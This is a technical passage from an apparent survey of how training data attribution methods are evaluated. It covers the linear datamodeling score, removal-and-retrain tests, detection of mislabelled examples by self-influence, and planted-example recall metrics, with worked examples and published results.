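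All these corrections reduce the number of models needed, but they still require retraining. Vary and colleagues trained 12,000 models for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 for each of the two text datasets, and published the models' outputs. Other researchers can test a new method against those outputs without retraining, provided they attribute models trained the same way.

### Published scores

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced SOURCE in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* and compared it with other methods on a three-layer network trained on a tenth of Fashion-MNIST. They retrained the network on 100 random halves of the data, using ten seeds per half. The table gives the LDS for scores from one model and for scores combined from ten. Representation similarity compares the network's internal activations for a training image and a test image.

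| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

SOURCE with one model did about as well as the influence function with ten, although it processes six checkpoints from its one training run. Extra models helped TRAK most and TracIn hardly at all. The influence function's rise from 0.30 to 0.45 implies, by the forecasting formula, a c of about 1.6 and a limit of roughly 0.48 with unlimited models. Averaging over more models would therefore probably not have closed the gap to SOURCE.

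They also tested a method that compares the average output of models trained with an example to that of models trained without it. This directly measures the example's average effect when training on random halves of the data, so it should do very well with enough models. With 512 models, it scored 0.11. A low LDS can therefore mean that a sound method used too few models.

The test setup can change a method's LDS substantially. In the GPT-2 test on WikiText-2 described earlier, Quirke and colleagues obtained an LDS of 0.26 for EK-FAC, 0.39 for SOURCE, and 0.18 for TrackStar, an influence function that compresses gradients to save storage. Vary and colleagues obtained 0.46 for EK-FAC on the same model and dataset, but they averaged scores from ten models, used random halves of the data, and averaged the retrained outputs over five seeds. Comparing SOURCE's 0.39 with EK-FAC's 0.46 would therefore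 wrongly suggest that EK-FAC is the better method.

MAGIC scored 0.98 in the same test, which is higher than the noise formula seems to allow. With a λ of 0.39 and one run per subset, even a perfect prediction of the average output would reach only 0.85. But in Quirke and colleagues' software, the runs on different subsets share a seed, so MAGIC can predict much of what counts as noise for the other methods. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it predicts the average over seeds.

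### Size and sign

Like any rank correlation, the LDS does not test the size of the predicted effects. It also does not test their sign, because every subset contains the same number of examples, so adding the same number to every score leaves the order of the sums unchanged. In the worked example, subtracting 10 from each score gives −5, −8, −9 and −13. All six sums fall by 20, so the LDS is still 0.886, even though every training example now looks harmful.

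A high LDS is therefore evidence about which examples help more than others, but not about which ones help at all. Someone who plans to delete every example with a negative score needs a further test. Using subsets of different sizes would show that the shifted scores above are wrong, because they imply that more data always makes the output worse. Comparing predicted changes in output with actual ones would test both the size and the sign of the predictions.

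*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis covering models with fewer weights than training examples, suggests that TRAK's scores are often wrong in size even where their ranking is useful. TRAK's linear approximation adds substantial error to the scores but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. The random projection can add much more error, and if it compresses the gradients too far, TRAK may no longer identify the influential examples reliably.

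### The top of the ranking

The few top-ranked examples in an instance-based explanation may have little effect on the LDS. Suppose ten training examples each raise the output by 1, while 5,000 others each raise it by 0.1 and another 5,000 each lower it by 0.1. If the effects add up, each example contributes to the output's variance across random halves of the training set in proportion to its squared effect. The ten large effects contribute 10 · 1² = 10, and the 10,000 small ones contribute 10,000 · 0.1² = 100.

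A method that gets all the small effects right but gives the ten most important examples a score of zero would have a correlation of √(100/110) = 0.95. A method that finds exactly those ten and gives everything else zero would have a correlation of √(10/110) = 0.30. The method with the lower correlation would produce perfect explanations, while the other would leave out every example that belongs in them.

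*LoRIF* compared the LDS, computed from 100 random halves of the training set, with a test that uses only the top-ranked examples and requires no retraining. Methods that did better on one generally did better on the other, except for representation similarity. But the best method can depend on the test. On CIFAR-10 with ten models, SOURCE did not have the highest LDS, although deleting its top-ranked images changed more predictions than deleting those of any other method.

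### Single deletions from the full dataset

The usual LDS compares models that are each trained on half the data, and an example can matter more in half the data than in all of it. For instance, the discussion of redundancy used two identical photographs of a fish. If the output is 1 when at least one copy is in the training data and 0 otherwise, deleting one copy from the full dataset changes nothing. In random halves of a large dataset, however, the output is always 1 when the first copy is present and 1 only about half the time when it is absent. Each copy therefore has an average effect of about 0.5.

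A method that correctly gives both copies an LOO effect of zero would do worse on the LDS than one that gives them 0.5 each. The 0.5 scores are more useful to someone who wants to delete both copies, but they are misleading if only one will be deleted.

Larger subsets are closer to the full dataset, but the differences between them are smaller and harder to measure. Bae and colleagues computed the LDS for subsets ranging from 30% of the data to all but one example. The ranking of the methods mostly stayed the same, but every method's LDS dropped sharply on neural networks when the subsets left out only one example. On linear and logistic regression models solved exactly, the influence function did better as the subsets grew, and its LDS was high even for single deletions. Training noise therefore probably caused the drop on neural networks.

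The *dattri* benchmark results fit this explanation. Of the nine methods that failed Deng and colleagues' LOO test on neural networks, six did better than chance on the LDS, and TRAK did much better. A method can therefore fail the LOO test even when its scores contain some information about the effects of training data.

There is also some evidence that scores fitted to random halves can predict the effects of small deletions from the full dataset. Ilyas and colleagues used their CIFAR-10 datamodels to predict the effect of removing between 10 and 1,280 chosen images. The predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.96, pooled over test images and deletion sizes. Datamodels fitted to subsets of other sizes predicted some kinds of removal better and others worse.

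### Effects that a sum cannot express

The fish photographs also break the additivity assumption, because the second copy adds nothing once the first is present. A sum can still approximate their joint effect. Giving each copy a score of 0.5 produces a Pearson correlation of 0.82 with the output over random halves, and no other pair of scores does better.

For some combinations of data, no sum of scores can predict the model's behavior. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which the model succeeds only if it has seen group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. This could happen if the first two groups say which city a person was born in, the other two say which country the city is in, and the test question asks for the country of birth.

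Heidari and colleagues score each group by its Shapley value, the average change in the output when the group joins the training data, taken over every order of adding the groups. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the predicted output for every pair is 1/2. But four of the six pairs succeed, and {1, 2} and {3, 4} fail. The LDS is undefined because the predictions are all the same, even though the Shapley values are exactly right.

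No other scores would do better. For any four scores, the sums for {1, 2} and {3, 4} add up to the total of all four, as do the sums for any other pair and the two groups it leaves out. If {1, 2} is near the top of the predicted ranking, {3, 4} must be equally near the bottom. The failing pairs therefore have the same average rank as the successful ones, and the Spearman correlation is zero whenever it is defined.

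Some datamodels include interactions and can predict a subset's output directly, without adding up scores. Heidari and colleagues tested several on small transformers that had to combine three pieces of information, each available from more than one group of training data. With eight groups, the direct predictions of a datamodel based on a kernel (a measure of how similar two subsets are) had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with the retrained outputs. When they reduced the same datamodel to one Shapley value per group and added those up, the correlation fell to 0.39. A linear datamodel had a correlation of 0.34 either way. The kernel datamodel therefore looks barely better than the linear one on the LDS, although its direct predictions are far more accurate.

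Heidari and colleagues designed that task to have strong interactions. The difference was smaller when they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, on documents linking sports with kinds of music. There, a linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance between unseen subsets, and one of their tensor datamodels, which allow interactions, explained 67%. The importance of interactions can also change during training. In a model learning arithmetic from eight groups of examples, the best possible sum left up to 66% of the variance unexplained partway through training, but 22% at the end.

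A low LDS can therefore come from the data rather than the attribution method. When the training data consist of a few groups, one can estimate how well any sum of per-group scores could predict the retrained models' outputs by fitting a linear datamodel to those outputs and testing it on new subsets. With thousands of individual examples, this check would need far more retrained models than computing the LDS does.

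## Removing the top-ranked examples

An instance-based explanation shows only the few highest-scoring training examples, and those examples may hardly affect the LDS. A more direct way to test them is to delete them, retrain, and see whether the prediction changes. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* defines the most influential images for a generated picture as those without which a retrained model would fail to reproduce it.

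### The procedure

1. Choose test examples that the model classifies correctly when trained on all the data.
2. For one test example, delete the k training examples with the highest scores.
3. Retrain from scratch with several seeds and average the results.
4. Record how much the loss rises, or whether the model now misclassifies the test example (a flip).
5. Repeat with larger values of k, then with other test examples and other attribution methods.

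The usual result is a curve of the share of flipped predictions against k. If the curve reaches 30% at k = 100, deleting 100 or fewer training examples was enough to flip 30% of the predictions. The better of two methods has the higher curve, because it needs fewer deletions to flip the same share of predictions.

If deleting 250 images flips a prediction, the smallest set that would flip it has at most 250 images, but it could have only 20. If the prediction doesn't flip, either the method chose the wrong images or the prediction doesn't depend on any small set. The curve can therefore show that one method beats another, but not how close either comes to choosing the best possible set.

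Counting flips also ignores how much the margin changes. If removing a method's top-ranked examples lowers the margin on one test image from 5 to 0.1, the drop isn't counted, but a drop from 0.2 to −0.1 on another image counts as a flip. Recording the change in margin or loss avoids this.

### The smallest sets that flip a prediction

Ilyas and colleagues used their datamodels to ask how few training images a CIFAR-10 prediction depends on. For each of 300 test images, they deleted the 10 training images with the largest coefficients, then 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280. They trained 20 networks after each deletion and estimated how many images they would have to delete for the average margin to reach zero.

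When they checked these estimates by retraining, only 67% of the test images flipped. Deleting 20% more training images raised this to 92%, so they reported the larger sets. For about half the test images, deleting 250 or fewer training images (0.5% of the training set) was enough, and for a fifth, deleting fewer than 40 was enough. The best competing method needed more than 600 deletions to flip a fifth.

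The competing methods were TracIn, distance between examples in the network's internal representations, and an influence function restricted to the last layer. None of them used close to the 300,000 networks that were trained to fit the datamodels. The result is therefore better evidence that small, decisive sets of training examples exist than that the competing methods can't find them.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried changing the labels of the top-ranked images instead of deleting them. Half the predictions flipped after at most 35 changes. Unlike deletion, though, relabeling doesn't show that a prediction depended on those images, because a wrong label teaches the model something false and can flip a prediction that deleting the images would not.

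### Comparing methods

In their paper on SOURCE, Bae and colleagues used the test to compare attribution methods. They chose 100 test examples that the model classified correctly under five seeds, tried six values of k, and retrained with three seeds each time. This takes up to 1,800 training runs per method.

Deleting SOURCE's top-ranked examples flipped more predictions than deleting those of the other methods. Its lead was larger for networks that put influence functions at a disadvantage, such as those trained for only three epochs or in two stages. In one two-stage experiment, a network trained first on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. Bae and colleagues attributed its predictions on test digits rotated by 30 degrees to first-stage training examples. SOURCE can treat the stages separately, but the influence function and TRAK had to treat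 both as one dataset.

To save computation, they stopped testing a test example once its prediction had flipped. The curve can therefore never fall, even if deleting more training examples would restore the correct prediction, and training noise can cause a flip at any of several values of k. Suppose a model misclassifies a test image under one seed in ten, regardless of which training examples are deleted. The image has a 59% chance of passing the initial check with five seeds. If two errors in three runs count as a flip, an image that passes has a 16% chance of flipping at one of the six values of k.

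A curve for random deletion would reveal these accidental flips. Bae and colleagues included one, drawing the deletions from the test example's own class. But random deletion is a very weak baseline. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so deleting 100 random cat images leaves about 98% of the cats that resemble the test image. Any method that finds similar images should do better.

### Similarity search

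Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, tested attribution based on resemblance alone. They trained a separate network on the CIFAR-10 images without labels. For each test image, they used this network to rank the training images of the same class by their similarity to it. The ranking used no information about the classifier whose predictions it was meant to explain. The table gives the share of 100 test images that flipped.

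| Ranking | Networks used for the scores | Fewer than 500 deletions | Up to 1,280 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 1 | 23% | 55% |
| Datamodels | 10,000 | 23% | 31% |
| TRAK | 20 | 16% | 28% |

Similarity search flipped more predictions than TRAK using 20 models, and at least as many as datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks. Datamodels fitted to 50,000 networks did better than similarity search. For about 40% of the test images, they found a smaller set of training examples whose removal flipped the prediction, and for 16% they found a larger one. Datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks did better still. On 30 ImageNet test images, similarity search found smaller sets than TRAK using four models.

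A classifier may rely on nearby training images of cats to label an unusual cat. If those images are removed, the closest remaining images may be dogs, and the prediction changes. Almost any method that selects a tight cluster of similar images from the right class can cause this change.

Retraining without the deleted images changed the prediction, so those images did matter. But similarity search would produce the same list for every classifier trained on CIFAR-10. If a method only matches similarity search, there is no evidence from this test that its scores contain anything specific to the model. The informative result is therefore how much a method outperforms the similarity-search baseline.

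In one experiment, Singla and colleagues used rankings computed for a ResNet-9 to choose which training examples to delete for a different network, MobileNetV2. Similarity search still worked well and now beat both TRAK with 100 models and datamodels fitted to 50,000 models. The largest datamodels still beat similarity search but did worse than they had on the ResNet-9, so part of their advantage probably came from capturing how the ResNet-9 in particular uses its data.

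The similarity baseline has to be strong. Earlier work dismissed similarity after comparing images using the internal representations of networks trained with labels. Singla and colleagues got better results by using representations learned without labels, choosing a distance measure that emphasises what distinguishes the test image from others in its class, and searching only that class. The similarity method in Bae and colleagues' comparison used the classifier's own representations, so SOURCE's lead over it is little evidence of how SOURCE would compare with this stronger version.

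Which method ranks examples best can also depend on k, the number of deletions allowed. Singla and colleagues found that Grad-Cos beat their similarity search when k was below 200 and lost to it when k was larger. The area under the whole curve would hide this difference, which matters because people who read explanations see only the top few examples.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) limits every method's selections to training examples from the test example's own class. This stops a method from scoring higher merely because it favours that class, but the test then can't check whether images from other classes mattered, such as the dog image in Koh and Liang's explanation of a fish.

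### Groups and single scores

A method can give exact LOO scores and still do badly on the removal test, because the test deletes examples together, while most methods score them one at a time. Suppose a model classifies a test image with a margin of 2. Deleting either training image a or its near-copy b alone lowers the margin by only 0.1, but deleting both lowers it by 2.5, which flips the prediction. Deleting either c or d alone lowers the margin by 0.5, and deleting both lowers it by 1. Exact LOO scores would rank c and d first, even though deleting both would not flip the prediction.

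*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) estimates how much deleting each training example would change the predicted probability, then looks for the smallest set whose estimated changes add up to a flip. This predicts how many examples must be removed as well as which ones. Retraining without that set is a stricter test than trying several values of k, because the method has to get the size of the effects right. The prediction can fail when the effects interact, as they do for a and b.

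Another option is to choose the set as a whole. One method in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* adds examples one at a time, each time picking the one whose removal, together with those already chosen, most increases uncertainty about the prediction. Once a is in the set, b becomes worth adding.

On Fashion-MNIST, this method flipped more predictions than the existing methods at every value of k. On CIFAR-10, TRAK's curve mostly overlapped with the new methods' curves. On a text task with BERT, an influence function using EK-FAC tended to do better at small k. The new method also differs from influence functions in other ways, so these results don't isolate the benefit of choosing examples jointly.

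### Deleting from both ends of the ranking

Deleting the top-ranked examples does not test negative scores. If a method gave every harmful example a score of zero, its curve would usually look the same. *LoRIF* therefore includes a second test that deletes the lowest-scoring examples, which should improve the model.

The experimenters trained GPT2-small on 232,585 passages of Wikipedia text. For each of ten test passages, they deleted between 128 passages and a quarter of the training set, from the top or the bottom of the ranking, and retrained the model with three seeds. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for a better model. The table gives the average change in perplexity from a model trained on all the data.

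| Passages deleted | Top, LoRIF | Top, LoGRA | Bottom, LoRIF | Bottom, LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 1% | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 10% | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 25% | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

Both methods put passages in a useful order. Deleting the top 128 passages in the LoRIF ranking raised perplexity by about 0.007 per passage, while deleting the top quarter raised it by about 0.0002 per passage. This is the pattern one would expect if the most important passages come first.

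The number of epochs was fixed, so deleting a quarter of the data also removed a quarter of the training steps. Some of the rise after top deletions may come from this shorter training. Deleting the same number of random passages would show how much. The improvement after bottom deletions is harder to explain this way, because less training normally makes a model worse.

Models were retrained on equal amounts of data for both methods, so the comparison is fair, but the differences are small. For top deletions, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero only at 25%. For bottom deletions, it excludes zero at 1%, 10% and 25%, always in favour of LoRIF. Testing only top deletions would have missed most of the evidence of a difference between the methods.

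### The cost of testing one prediction at a time

Each method deletes different examples for each prediction, so the retrained models can't be reused. *LoRIF*'s experiment needed 480 retrained models for two methods and ten test passages. For the LDS on CIFAR-10, Bae and colleagues trained 2,000 models, which could be reused for every method and up to 2,000 test images. The removal test therefore usually covers few test examples, which makes its results less certain.

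*Daunce* (2025) reduces the retraining needed for language models by using one set of retrained models for all the test questions that the model originally solved. It adds up each training example's scores over these questions, deletes the examples with the highest totals, fine-tunes again with three seeds, and counts how many of the questions the model now gets wrong. But this tests whether a method can find data that is useful for the task in general, so a method could pass while giving poor explanations of individual answers.

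### What removal and random subsets each miss

In the previous section's example, a method had a correlation of 0.95 over random halves of the data despite giving the ten most important examples a score of zero. The removal test would reveal this failure, because deleting the method's top ten examples would lower the output by only 1, compared with 10 for deleting the ten most important.

The removal test can also delete a whole cluster of similar examples, which random subsets almost never leave out in full. If a prediction depends on a cluster of 20 similar images, a random half of a large training set leaves out all 20 about once in a million draws. A method could therefore predict the outputs for random halves very well and still be wrong about what happens when the whole cluster is removed. Datamodels extrapolated well to targeted deletions on CIFAR-10, but a high LDS doesn't guarantee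 that another method will.

Conversely, the method that found only the ten most important examples would get a perfect removal result at k = 10, even though its correlation was just 0.30. Predicting what would happen without all the data from one website requires getting the small effects right too, because most of that data will rank far below the top.

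## Finding mislabelled examples

The tests so far all involve further training, and some need thousands of models. Experimenters can use much less compute by mislabelling some training examples on purpose and checking whether they can find them using the attribution scores. One trained model is enough, because the experimenters already know which labels are wrong.

1. Change the labels of a known share of the training set, often a random 10%.
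2. Train a model on the altered data.
3. Compute each training example's self-influence, its attribution score for its own loss.
4. Rank the examples from highest to lowest self-influence, and measure how early the mislabelled ones appear.

This imitates a person who works down the list and corrects every wrong label they come to.

### Why a wrong label raises self-influence

A photograph of a cat usually resembles many other cats in the training set. If we delete it and retrain the model, the model will still classify it as a cat, and the loss on it will hardly change. If someone has labelled the photograph "dog", nothing else in the data teaches the model that label, so deleting the photograph makes the loss on that label much higher. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains more generally that no other training example helps lower the loss on a one-of-a-kind example.

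For a two-class logistic regression, Koh and Liang's formula for the influence function gives

self-influence(z) = (1/N) · (1 − p)² · xᵀH⁻¹x

where x is the list of the example's features and p is the probability the model gives to its label, right or wrong. The factor (1 − p)² is 0.81 when p is 0.1 and 0.01 when p is 0.9, so it is large when the model disagrees with the label. The factor xᵀH⁻¹x is large when the features are unusual.

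The training loss, −log p, also rises when the model disagrees with the label, and it takes far less computation. Self-influence adds only information about how unusual an example's features are. Sometimes it adds nothing. In the earlier example of a mean fitted to 2, 4 and 9, each value's self-influence is two thirds of its squared error, so both measures rank the values in the same order.

Similarly, in neural networks, the Grad-Dot self-influence of an example is the squared length of its gradient, and TracIn adds up these squared lengths over the checkpoints. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) points out that influence functions and TracIn in effect measure the size of each example's gradient when they are used to find mislabelled examples. The gradient tends to be large when the loss is large, so ranking examples by training loss is the natural baseline.

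### The inspection curve and the AUC

The inspection curve plots the share of wrong labels found against the share of the training set inspected. The ROC curve also plots the share of wrong labels found, but against the share of correctly labelled examples inspected. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises the whole ranking in one number. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) defines the AUC equivalently as the probability that a random mislabelled example scores higher than a random correctly labelled one. Ties count as half, so Grad-Cos, whose self-influence is always 1, has an AUC of 0.5.

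Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, of which 100 have flipped labels. Method A ranks 60 of them in the first 100 places and 20 in the next 100, and spreads the other 20 evenly over the remaining 800. Method B spreads all 100 evenly over the first 360 places.

| Examples inspected | Flips found, A | Flips found, B | Flips found, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 28 | 10 |
| 200 | 80 | 56 | 20 |
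| 360 | 84 | 100 | 36 |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Under method B, a flipped example ranks above all 640 correct examples that come after place 360 and, on average, above half of the 260 correct examples in the first 360 places. The AUC is therefore (640 + 130)/900 = 0.86. Method A has exactly the same AUC but finds more than twice as many errors in the first 100 checks, so it is better when there is only time for that many. B is better when every error must be found.

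The inspection curve also depends on how many labels are wrong. If 40% are wrong, even a perfect ranking places only three quarters of them in the first 30% of the data. The AUC is easier to compare across noise levels because a perfect ranking always scores 1. However, *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) found that the share of errors found in the top 30% was generally a better predictor than the AUC of a language model's accuracy after the suspect examples were filtered out.

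### Early results

Koh and Liang ran the test on a logistic regression that recognises spam from the words in an email. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails, and repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips. Checking emails in order of self-influence worked better than checking those with the highest training loss first or checking at random. In this model, self-influence depends only on the loss and xᵀH⁻¹x, which is larger for emails with unusual features, so the information about unusual features must have helped.

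Garima and colleagues tested TracIn on a harder kind of labelling error. They first trained a model on correct labels, then changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class to which this model gave the highest probability. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-56, the top 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for an influence function and for representer points. Correcting the labels that TracIn found also raised test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other two methods.

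They did not compare against ranking by training loss, so the result shows that TracIn beat two other attribution methods but not that attribution was needed. Bae and colleagues also omitted this baseline when they used the PBRF to search for mislabelled MNIST images, comparing only against random inspection.

### How training loss compares

Later comparisons were less favourable to attribution than Koh and Liang's. *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data* (2020) compared loss with influence functions and representer points on neural networks. Ranking examples by loss did very well, to the experimenters' surprise, except on two models that had failed to learn the task. Influence functions did better on those two.

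*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* compared influence methods with loss on 22 tabular datasets with 40% of the labels changed. The two best influence methods ranked slightly above loss, but all three found about the same number of changed labels. The influence scores measured each example's effect on a separate validation set instead of its self-influence, so even information about other examples added little beyond loss.

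Loss also works less well once a large network has trained long enough to learn its wrong labels as well as its right ones, because the loss on both becomes small. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. They fine-tuned two image classifiers for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators. In the noisiest version, 40.2% of the labels are wrong, and by the end of training the classifiers had learned at least 99% of the wrong ones. At that point, loss, gradient length and self-influence each found the wrong labels with an AUC between 0.73 and 0.76.

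The formula for logistic regression shows why they fail together. If further training raises the probability of a wrong label from 0.1 to 0.99, the factor (1 − p)² in the example's self-influence falls from 0.81 to 0.0001. Retraining without the example could still raise its loss a lot, because the network would no longer have memorised the label, so the low self-influence is a poor estimate of the LOO effect. The earlier two-weight example of warm and cold starts had the same mismatch.

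Earlier checkpoints help because the network has not yet learned the wrong labels. In most of Li and colleagues' settings, TracIn summed over five checkpoints still separated right from wrong labels well, but the loss after two epochs separated them nearly as well. Most of TracIn's advantage here seems to come from using earlier checkpoints, and ordinary loss can be computed at those checkpoints too.

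This may also explain part of Garima and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10. Their network reached 99.6% accuracy on the altered training labels, so it had learned nearly all the errors. TracIn used checkpoints from epoch 30 onwards, while the influence function used only the final model. This difference cannot explain everything, because TracIn also performed better on MNIST, where training accuracy was about 90% and the network had probably learned few of the errors.

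The final model still contains information about which labels are wrong. In each layer, an example's gradient combines the network's activations, which depend on the image, with an error signal, which depends on the label. When the network learns a wrong label, the error signal shrinks but keeps much of its pattern. Li and colleagues ignore the gradient's size and compare its pattern with the average pattern for each class. The gradient of a cat image labelled "dog" matches the dog average poorly, and it matches the cat average better once the image is relabelled "cat". This method had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96 on the same final models. Self-influence misses this information because it depends on the gradient's size and not on how its pattern compares with those of other examples.

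### The dataset can matter more than the method

Wei and colleagues use further training as the reference value for people who have only the final model. To support this choice, they flipped 20% of the labels among the training examples they were going to leave out, trained further for one epoch, and computed the AUC of the resulting values. The table gives averages over 40 trials.

| Dataset | Task | AUC |
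|---|---|---|
| FICO | Predict credit risk | 0.758 |
| Folktables | Predict whether a person has a high income | 0.627 |
| SST-2 | Tell positive from negative film reviews | 0.995 |

They conclude that further training is aligned with finding mislabelled data. That is fair for the film reviews, but the score of 0.627 on Folktables is not far above chance. If further training is the right reference, an attribution method that matched it perfectly would also get only 0.627 on Folktables, so a good method can do badly in this test.

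A likely reason is that income is hard to predict. Suppose that in a two-class task, an example's features point to its correct label with probability q, and that q is the same for every example. The best possible detector flags labels that disagree with the features. It catches a share q of the flipped labels, but it also flags a share 1 − q of the correct ones, because some people have an unexpected income. Counting ties as half, its AUC is

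q · q + ½ · [q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q] = q

If the features predict the right label 75% of the time, no method can average an AUC above 0.75. In real data, some labels are easier to predict than others, which changes the limit, but an AUC still has to be judged against the best AUC possible on that dataset. Ranking the examples by their training loss on the same model gives a rough idea of what is possible.

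Results also vary widely on the same dataset. In the *dattri* benchmark, Deng and colleagues found that most methods beat chance on MNIST, some with an AUC close to 1, but only TRAK did so for a ResNet-9 trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.970 for self-influence from a variant of TRAK on the full CIFAR-10 training set with 10% of the labels corrupted. The top 20% of the ranking by self-influence contained 94.1% of the errors.

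The ranking of the methods also varies between experiments. TRAK did best in *dattri*, but when Panda and colleagues gave 20% of MNIST images wrong labels, TRAK found 13.85% fewer errors on average than f-INE, which did as well as TracIn. *Integrated Influence* (2025) reports similar AUCs for all the methods it compared on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These experiments differ in the network, the amount of training data and probably in how many wrong labels the network had learned, so their figures cannot be combined into a single ranking.

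Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that how well a method finds noisy labels can also depend on whether it measures influence on the loss, the raw score for a class or the margin. Switching from one to another may therefore improve a method's results without making its estimates more accurate.

### Real errors and difficult examples

Randomly flipped labels are unusually easy to find because they do not follow a pattern. Annotators often make the same mistake repeatedly. If they label every husky as a wolf, deleting one husky from the training set hardly changes the loss on it, because the model can still learn that label from the others. Its self-influence is therefore low.

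In *Make Every Example Count*, Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) compared artificial and real errors in Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries paired with Wikipedia passages and answers. They shuffled 10% of the answers and ranked the examples by self-influence in a fine-tuned language model. The top 30% contained 94% of the shuffled answers. They then looked up the ranks of 205 examples that experts had already checked. None of those with wrong labels were in the top 20%, and most of the faulty examples had low or middling self-influence.

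The sample is small, and the artificial errors were not at the very top of the ranking either. Only 29% of them were in the top 20%, slightly more than the 20% expected from checking at random. Bejan and colleagues suggest that other unusual examples already occupied the top places. The human errors in CIFAR-10N were easier to find, so methods can sometimes detect real errors. But a method that finds randomly flipped labels may not find the errors already in a dataset.

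Correctly labelled but difficult examples can also have high self-influence. If the training set contains only one cat of a rare breed, for example, the model can learn its label only by memorising it. Garima and colleagues found that, in their model of Californian house prices, the examples with high self-influence came from densely populated areas, where they considered memorisation reasonable. Such examples count as false alarms in the label-flip test, even though their high scores may be accurate.

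Deleting the examples with the highest self-influence can make a model worse. When Bejan and colleagues removed the top 10% from Natural Questions, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 59.05% to 58.49%. On a web-crawled translation dataset that is mostly noise, removing the top 90% raised the translation score from 21.4 to 30.5. Self-influence was useful for cleaning the very noisy data, but in the cleaner dataset the examples with high scores included some worth keeping.

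### Self-influence is more stable than influence on other examples

K and Søgaard doubted the stability of influence functions because of scores for individual test images. Bejan and colleagues asked whether self-influence is equally unstable. They trained each model twice, with different starting weights, data order and batch size, and compared the two self-influence rankings. They also compared models that differed in size or in attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates words to each other. The ranges cover different choices of layers and, in the first two rows, both TracIn and an influence function.

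| Difference between the two models | Spearman correlation | Overlap of the top tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Seed and batch size, Natural Questions | 0.78–0.95 | 78–88% |
| Seed and batch size, translation | 0.73–0.90 | 41–65% |
| Model size, Natural Questions | 0.43–0.63 | 42–68% |
| Type of attention, Natural Questions | 0.29–0.59 | 42–61% |

For influence functions between different examples, K and Søgaard found Spearman correlations below 0.07 and overlaps of at most 33%. The two experiments used very different models and data, so self-influence may not account for the whole difference. TracIn, for instance, was already fairly stable in K and Søgaard's tests. But self-influence is plausibly steadier because it depends mainly on how poorly the rest of the data supports an example's label, which is likely to be similar from one run to the next. The influence of one example on another also depends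 on the angle between their gradients, and a small change in that angle can reverse the influence's sign.

The lower correlations between different models mean that an example's high self-influence depends partly on the model. An engineer who ranks examples with a small model and uses the ranking to clean data for a larger one will remove some examples that would not have high self-influence in the larger model.

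### Passing the test without explaining a prediction

An instance-based explanation depends on how training examples affect a different example, which self-influence does not measure. Suppose a method scores each pair by multiplying the lengths of the two gradients:

score(z, t) = ‖g(z)‖ · ‖g(t)‖

The new method's self-influence is ‖g(z)‖², the same as Grad-Dot's, so the two methods always get the same AUC. But the new method ranks training examples by gradient length alone, so it shows the same "most influential" examples for every prediction. Suppose a test gradient is (1, 0) and two training gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 3). Grad-Dot scores the training examples 1 and 0, while the new method scores them 1 and 3. The new method therefore ranks the second example first, even though Grad-Dot estimates that it has no effect on the prediction.

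Grad-Cos, by contrast, fails this test but uses the angle between the gradients of two different examples, which the new method ignores. Its AUC of 0.5 is therefore not evidence for or against its explanations of test predictions.

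## Planted examples and known facts

To catch a method that gives every prediction the same explanation, experimenters can plant a different cause for each of several predictions and check whether the attribution scores point to the right one:

1. Add training examples that teach the model something it could not have learned elsewhere, such as an invented fact.
2. Train the model and confirm that it learned this.
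3. Compute attribution scores for test examples that depend on the planted material.
4. Measure how close the planted examples come to the top of the ranking.

Instead of planting examples, some experimenters use real facts that certain documents are known to state. This works on existing models, but makes it harder to be sure where a model learned a fact.

### Recall at k and mean reciprocal rank

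Recall at k is the share of a query's planted examples that appear among the k highest-ranked training examples. Some papers use the same name for the share of queries with at least one planted example in the top k. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) uses only the first planted example in each ranking:

MRR = (1/Q) · Σ 1/rank_q

Q is the number of queries, and rank_q is the position of the highest-ranked planted example for query q. Suppose two queries each have four planted examples.

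| Query | Ranks of the planted examples | Share in the top 10 | At least one in the top 10 | 1/rank of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5, 40, 200 | 0.50 | Yes | 1.00 |
| B | 4, 12, 13, 14 | 0.25 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.375 | 1.00 | 0.625 |

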